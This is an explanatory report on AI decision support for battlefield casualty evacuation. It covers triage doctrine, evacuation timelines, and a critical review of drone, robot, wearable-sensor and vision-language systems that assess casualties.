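# AI decision support for battlefield evacuation: interfaces, time pressure and the evidence

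## How a casualty is assessed and evacuated in combat

AI decision support for battlefield evacuation is software that helps people decide which wounded soldiers to move first, by what vehicle and when. It draws on medics' reports and, increasingly, on drone cameras and body sensors. It shows the result on a screen as a mark on a map, a ranked list or a recommended action, and a person still makes the decision. Armed forces want such tools because they expect wars to produce casualties faster than medics can treat them or vehicles can carry them. *Autonomous Platforms for Casualty Evacuation* (Nichols, 2024) cites a 2023 US Army war game that produced more than 21,000 casualties in seven days, or about 3,000 a day. US casualties in the Second World War averaged more than 800 a day.

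Evacuation is a chain of decisions by different people, each of whom sees a different part of the situation. Suppose mortar fragments hit four soldiers in one platoon within a minute, and one is bleeding heavily from a thigh wound.

### From the wound to the medic

While soldiers are under fire, medical care is little more than a tourniquet. The *Tactical Combat Casualty Care (TCCC) Guidelines* (2026), the standard US instructions from the Committee on Tactical Combat Casualty Care (CoTCCC), call this first phase "care under fire." The soldiers shoot back and take cover. If possible, the casualty crawls to cover and stops the bleeding without help. If nobody can tell where the blood is coming from, the tourniquet goes over the uniform, as high on the limb as it will fit. Soldiers generally leave airway problems until later.

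If the casualty cannot do this, a comrade does it, preferably the squad's combat lifesaver. The U.S. Army's health system manual, *FM 4-02* (2020), defines a combat lifesaver as an ordinary soldier with training beyond basic first aid, for whom medical work is a secondary duty. The Army requires at least one per squad or vehicle crew and recertification every 12 months, according to its *Shifting the Paradigm*. The lifesaver decides whether to treat the casualty immediately or move them first, and has little information beyond what they can observe of that one person, such as visible blood and whether the person answers.

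The medic takes over once there is some cover. The U.S. Army describes the medic as the first person in the medical chain who makes decisions based on medical training. In *Module 4* of the TCCC course for medics, the medic also directs any first responders at hand, who help expose and treat wounds, prepare stretchers and record basic information. The medic examines the casualty in a fixed order, known by the acronym MARCH: massive bleeding, airway, respiration, circulation, then head injury and hypothermia.

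The medic does most of the assessment by touch and sight. Under the CoTCCC guidelines, a weak or absent pulse at the wrist, or confusion without a brain injury, points to hemorrhagic shock, the failure of circulation from blood loss. A pulse oximeter, a small clip that measures oxygen in the blood, can give misleading readings when the casualty is in shock or very cold. Fuller electronic monitoring is possible only if someone has brought the equipment. When a medic puts a needle into the chest to release trapped air, one sign of success is a hiss, which battlefield noise can drown out.

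### Triage and the order of evacuation

Triage means sorting casualties by how urgently they need treatment when they cannot all be treated at once. Evacuation priority is the order in which they leave. US forces now use nearly the same terms for both, which simplifies radio traffic but makes it easier to miss the difference.

CoTCCC's *Supplement A (Triage in TCCC) to TCCC Guidelines* describes triage in two passes. In the first, the responder identifies urgent casualties, who are dying and need an immediate lifesaving step, and treats them on the spot. Everyone else is nonurgent. The second pass is slower and has three categories. Urgent casualties will survive only with immediate surgery, rapid resuscitation or other advanced treatment. Priority casualties need surgery or advanced treatment later. Routine casualties either have minor injuries or are "expectant", which means the medic expects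 them to die and gives them comfort and pain relief but few lifesaving measures.

For the four soldiers the two passes might come out like this:

| Casualty | First pass | Second pass | Order of treatment | Order of evacuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thigh wound, heavy bleeding | Urgent | Priority, once the tourniquet holds | First | Second |
| Small belly wound; talking at first, pulse now weak | Nonurgent | Urgent | Second | First |
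| Broken forearm, can walk | Nonurgent | Routine | Third | Third, or returns with the unit |
| Injuries beyond saving with the supplies at hand | Nonurgent | Routine (expectant) | Comfort and pain relief | Last |

The medic treats the soldier with the thigh wound first but evacuates him second, because a tourniquet applied in the field delays the need for surgery by hours. The soldier with the belly wound leaves first because a tourniquet can't reach a bleeding vessel inside the abdomen, so he needs a surgeon. The medic sets the order of treatment by what he can do on the spot, and the order of evacuation by who needs care that only a facility further back can give.

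Each category has a time limit, which varies by source. In the *2025 Ranger Medic Handbook* (2025), urgent casualties need surgery or other advanced care within two hours to save life, limb or eyesight, and priority casualties need evacuation within four. US air ambulance tables allow only one hour for urgent cases. The handbook's routine category covers everyone else, including the lightly hurt, the expectant (those not expected to survive) and, depending on the situation, the dead. This grouping does no harm when planning vehicle loads, but it would on a screen that a medic used to decide whom to check next, because it doesn't separate the lightly hurt from the dying.

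The three categories are a recent simplification. Remley, Shackelford and colleagues (2025), in *Triage in Action*, reviewed recent military mass-casualty incidents and found that in 93% of them responders had not used the formal tools, with their colored tags and five-category algorithms. They preferred to sort casualties quickly into urgent and nonurgent. The evidence comes from real incidents, but it is retrospective, and the review was written to support a change that the committee had already recommended. It shows what responders do under pressure, but not whether their patients fared better. Allies have also differed over the older schemes. In a reservation to NATO's *AJP 4.10*, a doctrine replaced in July 2026, the United States noted that its four categories and NATO's five had different color codes. Because of this difference, allies can misread a red or blue dot on a shared map.

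The number of casualties also changes the task. CoTCCC distinguishes three classes of mass-casualty event. Responders can manage the smallest on the scene. In the second, evacuation takes precedence over treatment. In the third, both evacuation and treatment are in short supply, and survival and palliative care take priority. In all three, the medic is supposed to keep reassessing casualties, because a tourniquet may slip, a pulse may fade, or a second vehicle may arrive, which is a reason to reconsider an expectant casualty.

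### The request and the vehicle

The medic or the platoon's leader then asks for transport, usually with a nine-line request, a short message in fixed order. The version in the *2025 Ranger Medic Handbook* begins with the pickup location, then the call sign and radio frequency, then the number of casualties in each category (urgent, urgent-surgical, priority, routine and convenience). Later lines include special equipment, how many casualties need a stretcher and whether the enemy is near the pickup site.

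An evacuation coordinator handles the medic's request. Under NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Medical Support* (2026), commanders and their medical staff set up a patient evacuation coordination cell for this work. The cell has to weigh the casualties' needs against the position and range of the vehicles, the free beds and surgical backlog at each facility, the roads, the weather and the danger to patients and crews. It also chooses the most suitable facility, which may not be the nearest. The coordinator knows far more than the medic about the evacuation system but far less about each casualty, since the soldier with the belly wound appears in line 3 of the request as a "1".

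The commander is responsible for how the whole system fits the operation. This includes deciding whether to expose a crew to danger or divert a vehicle from the fight to help the wounded, a decision medics cannot make.

Medical evacuation (MEDEVAC) uses designated vehicles or aircraft with medical personnel who continue care on the way. Casualty evacuation (CASEVAC) uses any transport heading the right way, without assured care. NATO would normally use CASEVAC only if it would get the casualty to the right facility safely and sooner than waiting for MEDEVAC, but in a large war CASEVAC may have to carry everyone who can do without care on the way. CASEVAC vehicles are not allowed to display the protective medical emblem. Nichols notes that people often use the two terms interchangeably, and that unmanned vehicles with some remote monitoring are making the distinction even less clear. The distinction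 matters for the four soldiers because the one with the broken forearm can ride in an empty supply truck, while the one with the belly wound may need blood before arrival.

The first stop is often a battalion aid station, where a physician or physician assistant can stabilize a casualty but not operate. Armies call this level Role 1. Role 2 adds blood, basic laboratory tests and more resuscitation, Role 3 is a field hospital, and Role 4 is a hospital at home or in another safe country. NATO's Role 2 facilities can perform surgery, but in the U.S. Army manual a Role 2 facility has no surgeon unless a forward surgical team has joined it. A coordinator or program that sends an urgent casualty to the nearest "Role 2" symbol on a map may therefore choose a facility that cannot perform surgery.

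The soldier with the thigh wound leaves on the second trip and goes to the aid station before reaching a surgeon. His tourniquet leaves less time than the "priority" category suggests. Under the CoTCCC guidelines, medics should replace a tourniquet with a dressing within two hours if other means will control the bleeding. After six hours, nobody should remove it without close monitoring and laboratory support.

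### The golden hour and 10-1-2

The phrase "golden hour" goes back to the American trauma surgeon R. A. Cowley, whom *The golden approach to trauma* quotes: "There is a golden hour between life and death." Cowley held that a critically injured person had less than 60 minutes. In 2009 US Defense Secretary Robert Gates made it an order. In the account given in *Casualty evacuation in arctic and extreme cold environments*, urgent surgical casualties were to receive damage control surgery within the hour, meaning a short operation to stop bleeding and contamination, with the full repair left for later. (How many lives the faster evacuation itself saved is a separate and harder question.)

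NATO uses a longer formula, 10-1-2 (+2). The targets are to control severe bleeding and secure breathing within 10 minutes of injury, provide emergency care that includes early resuscitation within one hour, and perform damage control surgery within two. The (+2) means that further specialist care should be no more than two hours' evacuation away after that surgery. British forces use a close variant in which the one-hour mark is arrival at a Role 1 post, according to *Clinical guidelines for complex extremity war wound management*. A one-hour limit can therefore refer to reaching an aid station or to having surgery, so a countdown on a display is of little use unless its designers specify which one it measures.

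Planners use these rules to decide how close to the fighting to put vehicles and surgical teams. The rules do not predict when a particular casualty will die. When the enemy, the distances or a shortage of vehicles makes the targets impossible to meet, the medical adviser explains the risk to the commander, who weighs it against the operation. In a formal reservation to the 2026 doctrine, Hungary said that it considers the timelines unachievable in a large war against a technically advanced enemy and that treating them as quasi-mandatory is very risky.

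Evacuation in past wars often took much longer than an hour. *Regenerative medicine and war* gives average times of about 12.5 hours in the Second World War and around five hours or more in Korea. In the Falklands in 1982, evacuation often took over eight hours. In Helmand, Afghanistan, between 2008 and 2012, British casualties reached professional care in 75 minutes on average, but there the enemy could do little to stop a helicopter. *Revised french military transfusion doctrine for large-scale combat operations* still treats the golden hour as central, but says modern air defenses can be expected to delay or prevent evacuation by air. Drones add to the problem, and Tucker (2026), in *Iran strikes exposed gaps in medical evacuation ops across Middle East*, reports that a US inspector general found the military still struggling to adapt. American planners have begun to speak of a "golden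 day," and in one exercise that the U.S. Army (2026) describes, trainee medics practice keeping casualties alive for 12 to 24 hours. In such a war, a ranking tool built around a 60-minute deadline would mark nearly every casualty as overdue, so it would be no use for ranking them.

### What a wrong category costs

Overtriage means rating a casualty as more urgent than the injuries warrant, and undertriage means rating one as less urgent. Civilian trauma systems usually accept a fair amount of overtriage to keep undertriage low, since an unnecessary ambulance trip does far less harm than a missed hemorrhage. Overtriage does more harm when vehicles are scarce, because an unnecessary trip can delay the evacuation of a more urgent casualty.

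Laine, Okkonen and colleagues (2025), in *Casualty Evacuation Process Comparison of Single Patient Evacuation With Unmanned Ground Vehicles*, modeled a small ground robot that carries one casualty at a time. If it starts at the front line, the *n*th casualty reaches the aid station after

T(n) = (S + 60·D/V) + (n − 1)·(S + 120·D/V) minutes,

where S is the loading time in minutes, D the distance in kilometers and V the speed in kilometers per hour. The first bracket is a one-way trip and the second a round trip. Take their loading time of two minutes, a distance of 5 km and a speed of 15 km/h, which lies in the middle of their range. The first casualty then arrives after 22 minutes, the second after 64 and the third after 106.

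Suppose someone ranks the thigh wound above the belly wound. The soldier with the thigh wound reaches the aid station 42 minutes sooner, which helps little while the tourniquet holds. The soldier with the belly wound arrives 42 minutes later, more than an hour in total, and the surgeon is still further back. CoTCCC warns that a delay of more than an hour before transfusion or damage control surgery significantly reduces the odds of survival. When a vehicle carries one casualty at a time, overtriage of one has the same effect as undertriage of the next. If the vehicle were an armored ambulance with four stretcher places, like the one in the same study, both soldiers would leave together and the mistake would delay neither. The harm from a wrong category therefore depends on how many places there are, which the medic often does not know when assigning the category. In combat, overtriage also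 sends a vehicle, and perhaps a crew, through danger for a trip that could have waited.

### Situational awareness and decisions under time pressure

Whether the medic assesses the belly wound correctly depends on what researchers call situational awareness. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026), a study based on interviews with 25 US ambulance clinicians, uses Mica Endsley's standard definition, which has three levels. The first is perception, when the medic notices that the pulse at the wrist has become weak. The second is comprehension, when the medic understands that a weak pulse, a small hole in the abdomen and little blood on the ground together mean internal bleeding. The third is projection, when the medic predicts that this soldier will probably collapse before a second vehicle can return, and so must be on the first.

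Each level can fail separately. A medic absorbed in a procedure may not feel the pulse change or hear the radio. Two people may notice the same pale, quiet soldier, and one may suspect shock while the other suspects fear. A medic who understands the injury but hasn't looked ahead will react to the collapse instead of preparing for it. Hou and colleagues also distinguish what each team member needs to know for their own job from what several members all need to know. The medic and coordinator share little information, just a location and a few numbers. If the medic upgrades the belly wound to urgent after sending the request, and the update never gets through, the coordinator will still be planning around the old priority.

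Under time pressure, an experienced medic usually recognizes the situation as a familiar kind and thinks of an action that fits, rather than listing and comparing options as someone with more time could. The medic quickly runs through the action mentally, then carries it out if no problem turns up, or else adjusts it or tries another. The psychologist Gary Klein named this recognition-primed decision-making. It is fast and, among experienced people, usually sound. In the research that Hou and colleagues review, experts do better than novices because they have more patterns to draw on and build an accurate picture sooner. Novices can decide in the same way but know fewer patterns.

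The method fails when the situation only looks familiar. A fit young soldier can lose a lot of blood and keep talking, and so look like someone with a minor wound. Confusion after a blast can come from either a head injury or blood loss. For that case, the CoTCCC guidelines replace the medic's judgment with a rule to treat for hemorrhagic shock if the cause is uncertain. Recognition also fails when the medic has no pattern to match, as with a first chemical casualty, or when noise, darkness or narrowed attention hides the one cue that would have shown the match was wrong. People also tend to hold on to their first impression, which is a good reason for the repeated triage that doctrine requires.

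Stress affects some parts of a medic's work more than others. In a simulated cardiac emergency described by Hou and colleagues, paramedics under high stress still carried out their well-rehearsed checklist steps, but their overall performance, communication and later recall of the case got worse. This was a civilian simulation with a single patient, so it can only suggest how a medic would perform with four casualties under shellfire. It is consistent with observational research cited by Laine and colleagues, in which errors became more likely in mass-casualty conditions. If the pattern holds in combat, a medic under stress will probably still apply a tourniquet correctly, but is more likely to make mistakes when ranking casualties, sending the radio message or remembering who was getting worse.

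### Where an AI display could enter

Software could be used at four points in this chain, the first of which is finding the casualties. Nobody may know that four soldiers are down, or where they are, until someone reaches them or they call out. A drone camera or a body sensor might report it sooner.

For the next step, assessment, *Opportunities for Artificial Intelligence in Operational Medicine* (Rakhilin, Morris and colleagues, 2025) lists models under development to detect early signs of shock, chest injury and hemorrhage. Some predict a casualty's condition up to 60 minutes ahead, which helps with projection, the part of situational awareness where a busy medic is weakest. One such program, TRACIR, was trained on data from more than 7,000 patients of a medical center's emergency transport service in Pittsburgh. Data from these civilian patients may not apply well to soldiers with fragment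 wounds, and a medic short of time may accept wrong outputs along with the right ones (automation bias).

The third point is ranking, where a program could propose the second-pass categories or keep the list current as conditions change. The US research agency DARPA's program In the Moment works on this kind of triage. The fourth point is assigning transport, which is more the coordinator's problem than the medic's. Rakhilin and colleagues mention work on where to place evacuation assets and how to dispatch them, with Afghanistan as an example. This task suits a computer best of the four because much of the information it needs, such as bed counts, distances and vehicle positions, is already in numbers. But errors from the earlier steps carry over into it. A casualty the software never found is missing from the ranking, and a wrong category appears in line 3 as a plain number, with nothing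 to make the coordinator doubt it.

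## What drones and body sensors can tell about a casualty

A program needs information about each casualty before it can rank them. A medic gets that information by feeling for a pulse, opening the uniform and asking questions. Drones, ground robots and body sensors have to rely on video, radar echoes and electrical signals instead. Several research teams have built systems that assess casualties from such signals, but have tested them on actors, manikins, healthy soldiers and training videos rather than on wounded soldiers. The results show which signs the systems can recognize, but not whether they would pick the right casualty to move first.

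### From raw data to a suggestion

If a drone reaches the four soldiers hit by mortar fragments before the medic does, the software first has to find them. A detector, a neural network trained on labeled pictures, draws a box around each person in each video frame. Detectors trained on ordinary photographs do poorly on video shot from above, where people look small and often overlap. *ATRACT* (Ahmad, Pina and colleagues, 2026) describes a British system of the same name that combines drone video with worn sensors. Its developers therefore retrained a standard detector on their own aerial footage.

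The software then has to follow each person from frame to frame. If two soldiers cross paths, or one leaves the picture and comes back, the software can swap their identities and pair one soldier's heart rate with the other's movements. ATRACT reduces this risk by checking whether each box continues a smooth path from earlier frames.

ATRACT judges posture and movement by cropping the box around each person from each frame and stacking the crops in time order. A neural network condenses the stack into 512 numbers that describe how the person moved. The order matters because a limp and a crawl may be hard to tell apart in a single frame. Other systems fit a stick figure of joints to the image, and the figure also shows whether a wound is on an arm or the torso.

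Vital signs come either from a sensor on the body or from a camera or radar nearby, and the software has to match them to the right person. *A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models* (Hughes, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) describes a University of Pennsylvania system that matches them by position. The drone calculates each casualty's location from its own GPS position and camera angle. A ground robot then drives there and makes a second estimate with a laser scanner. If the two estimates are within 2 m, the software treats them as the same person. Soldiers who fall side by side can be closer together than that, so the software might merge two casualties or record one's injuries under the other.

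Finally, the system combines the readings into one assessment. It can compare each reading with fixed limits, calculate probabilities from rules that experts supply, or, as ATRACT does, learn from labeled examples how to combine the readings.

### Vital signs without touching the casualty

The Pennsylvania team tried six ways of measuring heart rate or breathing from a distance. Volunteers moved, covered their chests or changed position, as casualties might, while wearing chest belts that provided readings for comparison.

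| Method | What it measures | Where it works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color video of skin | Slight color change with each heartbeat | Clear view of bare skin | Covered skin, movement, poor light |
| Neural network trained on face videos | Heart rate and breathing | Good light, visible face | Tends to give an average value whatever the true one |
| Millimeter-wave radar | Chest movement from heartbeat and breathing | Person lying still, even in the dark | Body movement drowns out the heartbeat |
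| Pulsed radar | Chest movement from breathing | Facing the front of the chest | From the side |
| Thermal camera | Warm breath at the nostrils | Breath and skin at least 5 °F warmer or cooler than the air | Hidden face, air close to body temperature |
| Event camera, which records only changes in brightness | Chest movement from breathing | Still person, still background | Even a twitch |

The neural network's failure is the most dangerous because it is hard to notice. Its heart rates looked reasonable, and the team used it in the first year of the competition. Further analysis suggested that it tended to output 72 to 78 beats per minute regardless of the true rate. Most resting volunteers have a heart rate near that range, so the method would look accurate when tested on them, but it would make a bleeding soldier with a heart rate of 130 look healthy.

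In the second year the team switched to radar for heart rate and used a loudspeaker on the robot to ask casualties to keep still. This works only if the casualty can hear and obey, and a confused or frightened one may not. For breathing, the team used the thermal camera, or radar when the camera gave no result. In good conditions, the camera agreed with the chest belt about 90% of the time. All of these measurements came from ground robots. Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* that a drone is poorly suited to the task because its own movement can hide the small rise and fall of a chest.

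### ATRACT and its six acted behaviors

According to its website, the ATRACT project aimed to develop a drone system that would locate casualties, assess the severity of their injuries and monitor them for medics on their way, all within the first ten minutes after injury. The project ended in April 2026, according to Edge Hill University's *ATRACT* page. Ahmad and colleagues have reported an experiment on a much narrower task.

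A small commercial drone filmed school cadets, who each wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing rate, posture and movement. The cadets acted out four "injured" behaviors (arm injury, head injury, limping, and walking then collapsing) and two "uninjured" ones (crawling and running).

A healthy cadet acting out an arm injury still has a healthy heart rate, so the researchers simulated the readings of injured people. They trained a generative network on the records of more than 90 intensive-care patients. The network learned to compress a patient's readings into a few numbers and to rebuild them from those numbers plus a diagnosis. Given a cadet's readings and a diagnosis, it shifted the readings toward those of patients with that condition. The researchers paired arm injury with bleeding, collapse with cardiac arrest, and head injury with brain injury. They confirmed that the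 altered readings were on average closest to those of the intended patients. But intensive-care patients are usually already being treated, so their readings may differ from those of a soldier in the first minutes after a wound.

A second network condensed the sensor readings into 128 numbers. The system joined these to the 512 from the video and chose one of the six behaviors. These were the main results:

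| Input | ATRACT's own video network | Larger pretrained video network |
|---|---|---|
| Video alone | 71.4% | not reported in the main text |
| Video and sensors, cadets' real readings | 71.4% | 85.7% |
| Video and sensors, simulated injured readings | 85.7% | 85.7% |

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that combining video with sensors improves accuracy to 85.7%, but their own network improved only with simulated readings, not with the cadets' real ones. The generator made the simulated readings by altering each cadet's real readings according to the injury the cadet was acting, so they contain information about the right answer. If the test clips also had simulated readings, the classifier could have gained accuracy by recognizing the generator's output. Sensors without video did best when they included posture. Heart rate and posture together reached 71.4%, as good as video, while all four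 readings reached only 57.1%.

These percentages may come from only about seven test clips. The main text of the paper does not give the size of the test set, but 28.6, 42.9, 57.1, 71.4 and 85.7% are all multiples of one seventh, and only one reported accuracy, 25.6% for heart rate alone, does not fit. ATRACT's own network also got five of the six behaviors entirely right and arm injury entirely wrong. About seven clips would produce both patterns, although a larger set could produce them by chance. If there were seven, the difference between 71.4% and 85.7% is a single clip, and the 95% confidence interval around 85.7% runs from roughly 49% to 97%.

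Even a perfect score would not show that the system can triage, because it classifies acted behavior, not clinical urgency. It counts a crawling soldier as uninjured, though a soldier with a shattered leg may also crawl. The soldier with the belly wound, sitting quietly against a wall, fits none of the six behaviors. The design includes a final step that grades injuries as low, mild or severe, but the published accuracies are for behaviors only. Ahmad and colleagues describe the system as still limited for battlefield use.

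### Filling gaps with expert rules

Two American university teams tested their robots under harder conditions in the DARPA Triage Challenge, a US government competition in which robots assess volunteers and manikins made up as casualties. *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry developed at Carnegie Mellon University. Its drones and four-legged robots carried separate detectors for bleeding, wounds, breathing trouble and alertness. The detectors often returned no result, so the team added a Bayesian network to infer the missing ones.

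A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. If Pa(Xᵢ) stands for the direct causes of finding Xᵢ, the probability of any full set of findings is

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | Pa(X₁)) × … × P(Xₙ | Pa(Xₙ)).

The team had no suitable data from which to learn these probabilities, so it interviewed three emergency medicine experts. It assigned 0.8 to 0.95 to links the experts said "almost always" held, such as the one from a leg amputation to severe bleeding, and 0.4 to 0.6 to moderate links.

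The network can also reason backward, from an effect to its cause. The experts' rules give a casualty with a head wound a 0.7 probability of having closed eyes. Assume, for illustration, that one casualty in five has a head wound and that one in ten of the others has closed eyes. If a camera reports closed eyes, the probability of a head wound rises from 0.2 to

(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.64.

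The system can therefore report a probable head wound that no camera has detected. It also treats each detector's label as fact, so if a detector labels a squint as closed eyes, the system calculates the same result as if the eyes were closed.

The trial covered 20 casualties in two scenarios, an open battlefield and a convoy ambush. A hardware failure ruled out a third scenario. With nine findings per casualty, there were 180 to report. The detectors alone attempted 55 and got 25 right. With the network, the system reported 171 and got 96 right. The nine it did not report were for a casualty the robots never found. The share of all findings reported correctly therefore rose from 14% to 53%. The papers call this an improvement in "triage accuracy," but neither reports how often the system put a casualty in the right triage category.

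Most of the improvement came from answering more often. Among the findings it reported, the share that was correct rose only from 46% to 56%. For example, the detectors never reported on head wounds, yet the network gave 19 answers about them, all inferred from other signs and the experts' starting assumptions. Of these, 15 were right, but if most of the casualties had no head wound, a program that always answered "normal" might have done as well. The 2026 paper on the same trial compares the system only with random guessing, which is easier to beat. A medic would want to know which findings a robot had measured and which it had inferred.

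Because data were scarce, the Pennsylvania team retrained existing large image models on about 500 simulated casualties, then used whichever model did best on each kind of injury. The best accuracy was 83.5% for head wounds, 74.6% for the torso and between 64% and 69% for the limbs. The models were weakest on severe bleeding, which is the first thing a medic looks for and matters most in the first minutes. On this yes-or-no question, where tossing a coin would give 50%, the three models scored between 43.9% and 50.5%. Carnegie Mellon's detectors did no better, with six right out of 12 attempts, though the Bayesian network raised this to 12 out of 19. Severe bleeding is probably hard to detect because a photograph can show blood without showing whether it is still flowing.

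### Worn sensors and fixed limits

A sensor that a soldier already wears avoids the problems of finding the person and seeing the skin. *Smart Medical Evacuation Support System for the Military* (Krygier, Lubkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the most complete systems of this kind, developed by Poland's military. A forehead band and chest belt measure heart rate, breathing rate, blood oxygen and systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two usual figures). The system estimates blood pressure from the time between the heart's electrical signal and the pulse's arrival at the forehead. The soldier's radio sends the readings to headquarters once a minute.

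The software checks the readings one after another. The normal ranges are 9 to 20 breaths a minute, 50 to 110 heartbeats a minute, a systolic pressure of 100 to 180 and blood oxygen of at least 94%, unless a soldier's personal limits differ. The software marks a soldier green if all four readings are normal, yellow if any is abnormal and red if any is critical. A later normal reading doesn't reverse a yellow or red mark. Blue means no heartbeat. The developers have not published the critical limits.

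Within a color, a "chance of survival" figure can set the order of evacuation. For a yellow casualty it is

100 − 25 × √(d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + d₄²),

where each d is how far one reading has moved from the green limit (0) toward the red limit (1). For a red casualty the formula starts from 50, and each d measures the distance into the red range. If blood pressure is at the far end of the red range and everything else is acceptable, the result is 25%. Despite its name, the figure is a measure of how abnormal the readings are. The developers did not derive it from records of who lived and who died, so 25% does not mean that one in four such soldiers would survive.

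Thirty healthy volunteers wore the system while marching, running and crawling. Krygier and colleagues list readings from 13 of them, of whom the system rated six red, five yellow and two green. The team deliberately triggered some of the alarms, for example by making a soldier run with a heavy load or by loosening an oxygen sensor. The test therefore shows that the rules respond to abnormal readings, and that hard exercise or a loose sensor can make a healthy soldier look like an urgent casualty. It does not give a false-alarm rate for ordinary use.

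The system treats missing readings inconsistently. Krygier and colleagues write in one place that a missing reading lowers the reliability score shown with the color, and in another that the system calculates no color until all four readings are available. One soldier in the table is rated green, with a 100% chance of survival, despite a breathing rate of zero, which could mean that the sensor is disconnected or that the soldier isn't breathing. Another soldier with a breathing rate of zero is rated yellow with a 25% chance, although yellow is supposed to cover 51 to 99%. In a test with artificial signals, poor signal quality produced blue, the color for a soldier without vital signs. A coordinator who trusted that color might send the vehicle to someone else.

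*Integrating Wearable Sensor Data With an AI-Based, Protocol-Flexible Triage Platform* (Alnuaimi, 2025) proposes remedies for some of these problems. The planned software would store readings during a network outage and send them later, reject impossible values such as 500% blood oxygen, and use motion data to separate exertion from injury. It would also let medics switch between national triage schemes. The paper reports no test data, and its 30% cut in triage time and 85% agreement with experts are projections. The check for impossible values would also miss many bad readings that are physically possible, such as the 45% blood oxygen recorded for one Polish volunteer. The platform would have raised an alarm for that volunteer because it classes any blood oxygen reading below 85% as red.

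### A model that answers questions about a scene

A vision-language model takes pictures and a written question and produces a written answer. *TC3-VLM* (Kim, Chng and colleagues, 2026) adapted one to combat casualty care. The team collected 374 public videos, about 52 hours in all, mostly instructional. Other AI models turned these into 7,585 questions and answers, which the team used to retrain a fairly small model.

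Two AI judges gave the retrained model an average of 4.58 out of 5 for its answers to 1,201 questions from videos it had not trained on. It scored 4.03 before retraining, and a general model nine times its size scored 4.36. The judges came from the same model families that had generated the training material, so their scores may have favored the retrained model. Two clinicians compared 40 pairs of answers from an older version of the model, with one answer in each pair from before retraining and one from after. One clinician preferred the retrained version's answer in 52% of pairs and the other in 78%.

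TC3-VLM does not sort casualties or read vital signs, and Kim and colleagues present it as an aid for training and reference. It has no separate mechanism for handling missing information, and a model of this kind may invent details to fill a gap. Of 149 sampled answers from before retraining, 41 contained errors of military medical doctrine, and 12 of those described procedures or observations that were not in the video. Retraining fully corrected four of the 12 and partly corrected one. The videos were mostly clean and well framed, so the model may do worse with shaky, partly blocked footage from a real point of injury.

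### What stays hidden

The most serious gap in all of these systems is in detecting internal bleeding. A camera can't see blood collecting in the abdomen, and the body masks the loss for a while by speeding up the heart and narrowing the blood vessels. A training video quoted by Kim and colleagues describes only a slightly raised heart rate after an adult loses one of the normal five liters of blood. Krygier and colleagues also note that blood pressure responds "with delay."

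While he is still talking, the soldier with the belly wound might have a heart rate of 105, 20 breaths a minute, a systolic pressure of 104 and blood oxygen of 97%. All four are within the Polish system's limits, so it would rate him green with a 100% chance of survival. Worn sensors keep measuring while the medic is busy with the thigh wound, so they could show a heart rate climbing from 80 to 105 over ten minutes, but a program that only compares each reading with a fixed limit cannot detect that trend. Lubkowski, Krygier and colleagues (2023), in *Decision Support System Proposal for Medical Evacuations in Military Operations*, mention that a later version could use an index based on the shape of the pulse wave to detect bleeding earlier. The two American robot teams' lists of findings do not include blood pressure.

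Cameras also miss wounds that are out of view. A fragment can leave a small entry hole hidden under a uniform or body armor, or on the side the casualty is lying on. Color video can measure a pulse only from exposed skin, though radar can detect chest movement through clothing. A brain injury may show only as confusion. A robot can check for this by asking a question and analyzing the reply, if the surroundings are quiet enough.

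Darkness rules out most methods that use color video. The Pennsylvania team worked around this by using thermal cameras and combining several exposures into one brighter picture. That helps with assessing wounds, but not with a pulse measurement that needs ten seconds of continuous video. The Carnegie Mellon trial included fog, dust, background noise and casualties under debris or inside vehicles. The detectors gave an answer for only 31% of findings in that trial, and brief sensor failures were often the reason for the missing answers.

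Jamming can stop a sensor's reading from arriving even when the sensor still works. The Pennsylvania robots store their findings and send them when the radio link is strong, so a weak link delays the information rather than losing it. In the first year they had to send pictures to a base station for analysis, but in the second they analyzed them on board, which makes them less dependent on the link. The Polish system needs regular transmissions, so it can't work under radio silence, when units stop transmitting for security. ATRACT's chest sensor has a range of about 300 yards, which Lubkowski and colleagues consider too short for tactical use. GPS jamming could also disrupt the Pennsylvania system's matching, since an error of a few meters is enough to prevent it from matching a casualty to the drone's record of them. The published accounts of these field trials mention no deliberate jamming.

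### What 85% accuracy would mean for 40 casualties

Suppose a future system overcomes most of these problems and assesses 40 casualties, 8 of whom are urgent. It flags 85% of the urgent casualties (its sensitivity) and leaves 85% of the others unflagged (its specificity). These figures are assumed. None of the systems above has been shown to achieve them for clinical urgency, and ATRACT's 85.7% measures something else.

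On average, the system flags 0.85 × 8 = 6.8 urgent casualties and 0.15 × 32 = 4.8 who are not urgent. That makes 11.6 flags, about two in five of them false, and 1.2 urgent casualties without a flag. If the errors are independent, the chance that it catches all eight is only 27%. The share of false flags depends heavily on how many casualties are urgent:

| Urgent, out of 40 | Flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false | Urgent casualties missed |
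|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.4 | 5.7 | 77% | 0.3 |
| 8 | 11.6 | 4.8 | 41% | 1.2 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 3.0 | 15% | 3.0 |

Despite the false flags, such a system may be useful to a medic who can quickly check 12 flagged people instead of 40. It is less useful if the flags alone decide who leaves first. The ground robot that carries one casualty at a time needs 42 minutes for each further trip. If it collects the flagged casualties in random order, each urgent casualty among them waits behind an average of 2.4 falsely flagged ones, which adds about an hour and 40 minutes. An urgent casualty whom the system missed would wait for all the flagged ones to leave and would reach the aid station after more than eight hours, unless someone checked again.

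## Whether the system should inform, advise or decide

There are three main designs for programs that assess casualties. In information synthesis, a display gathers the findings and highlights the worrying ones without proposing an action. In recommendation, the system also names a category or a next step. In delegation, the system makes the decision.

For the soldier with the belly wound, an information display might show a small hole in the abdomen and a rising heart rate. A recommendation would add "urgent, evacuate first." If the decision were delegated, the system would list him as urgent in the evacuation request and send it while the medic was still working on the thigh wound.

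Information synthesis can start early, because a system can display a weak pulse as soon as someone measures it but needs enough findings before it can recommend anything. Synthesis also leaves the reasoning to the medic, who may notice that a reading doesn't fit the patient's condition. However, the medic may have to do that reasoning while treating a wound with both hands.

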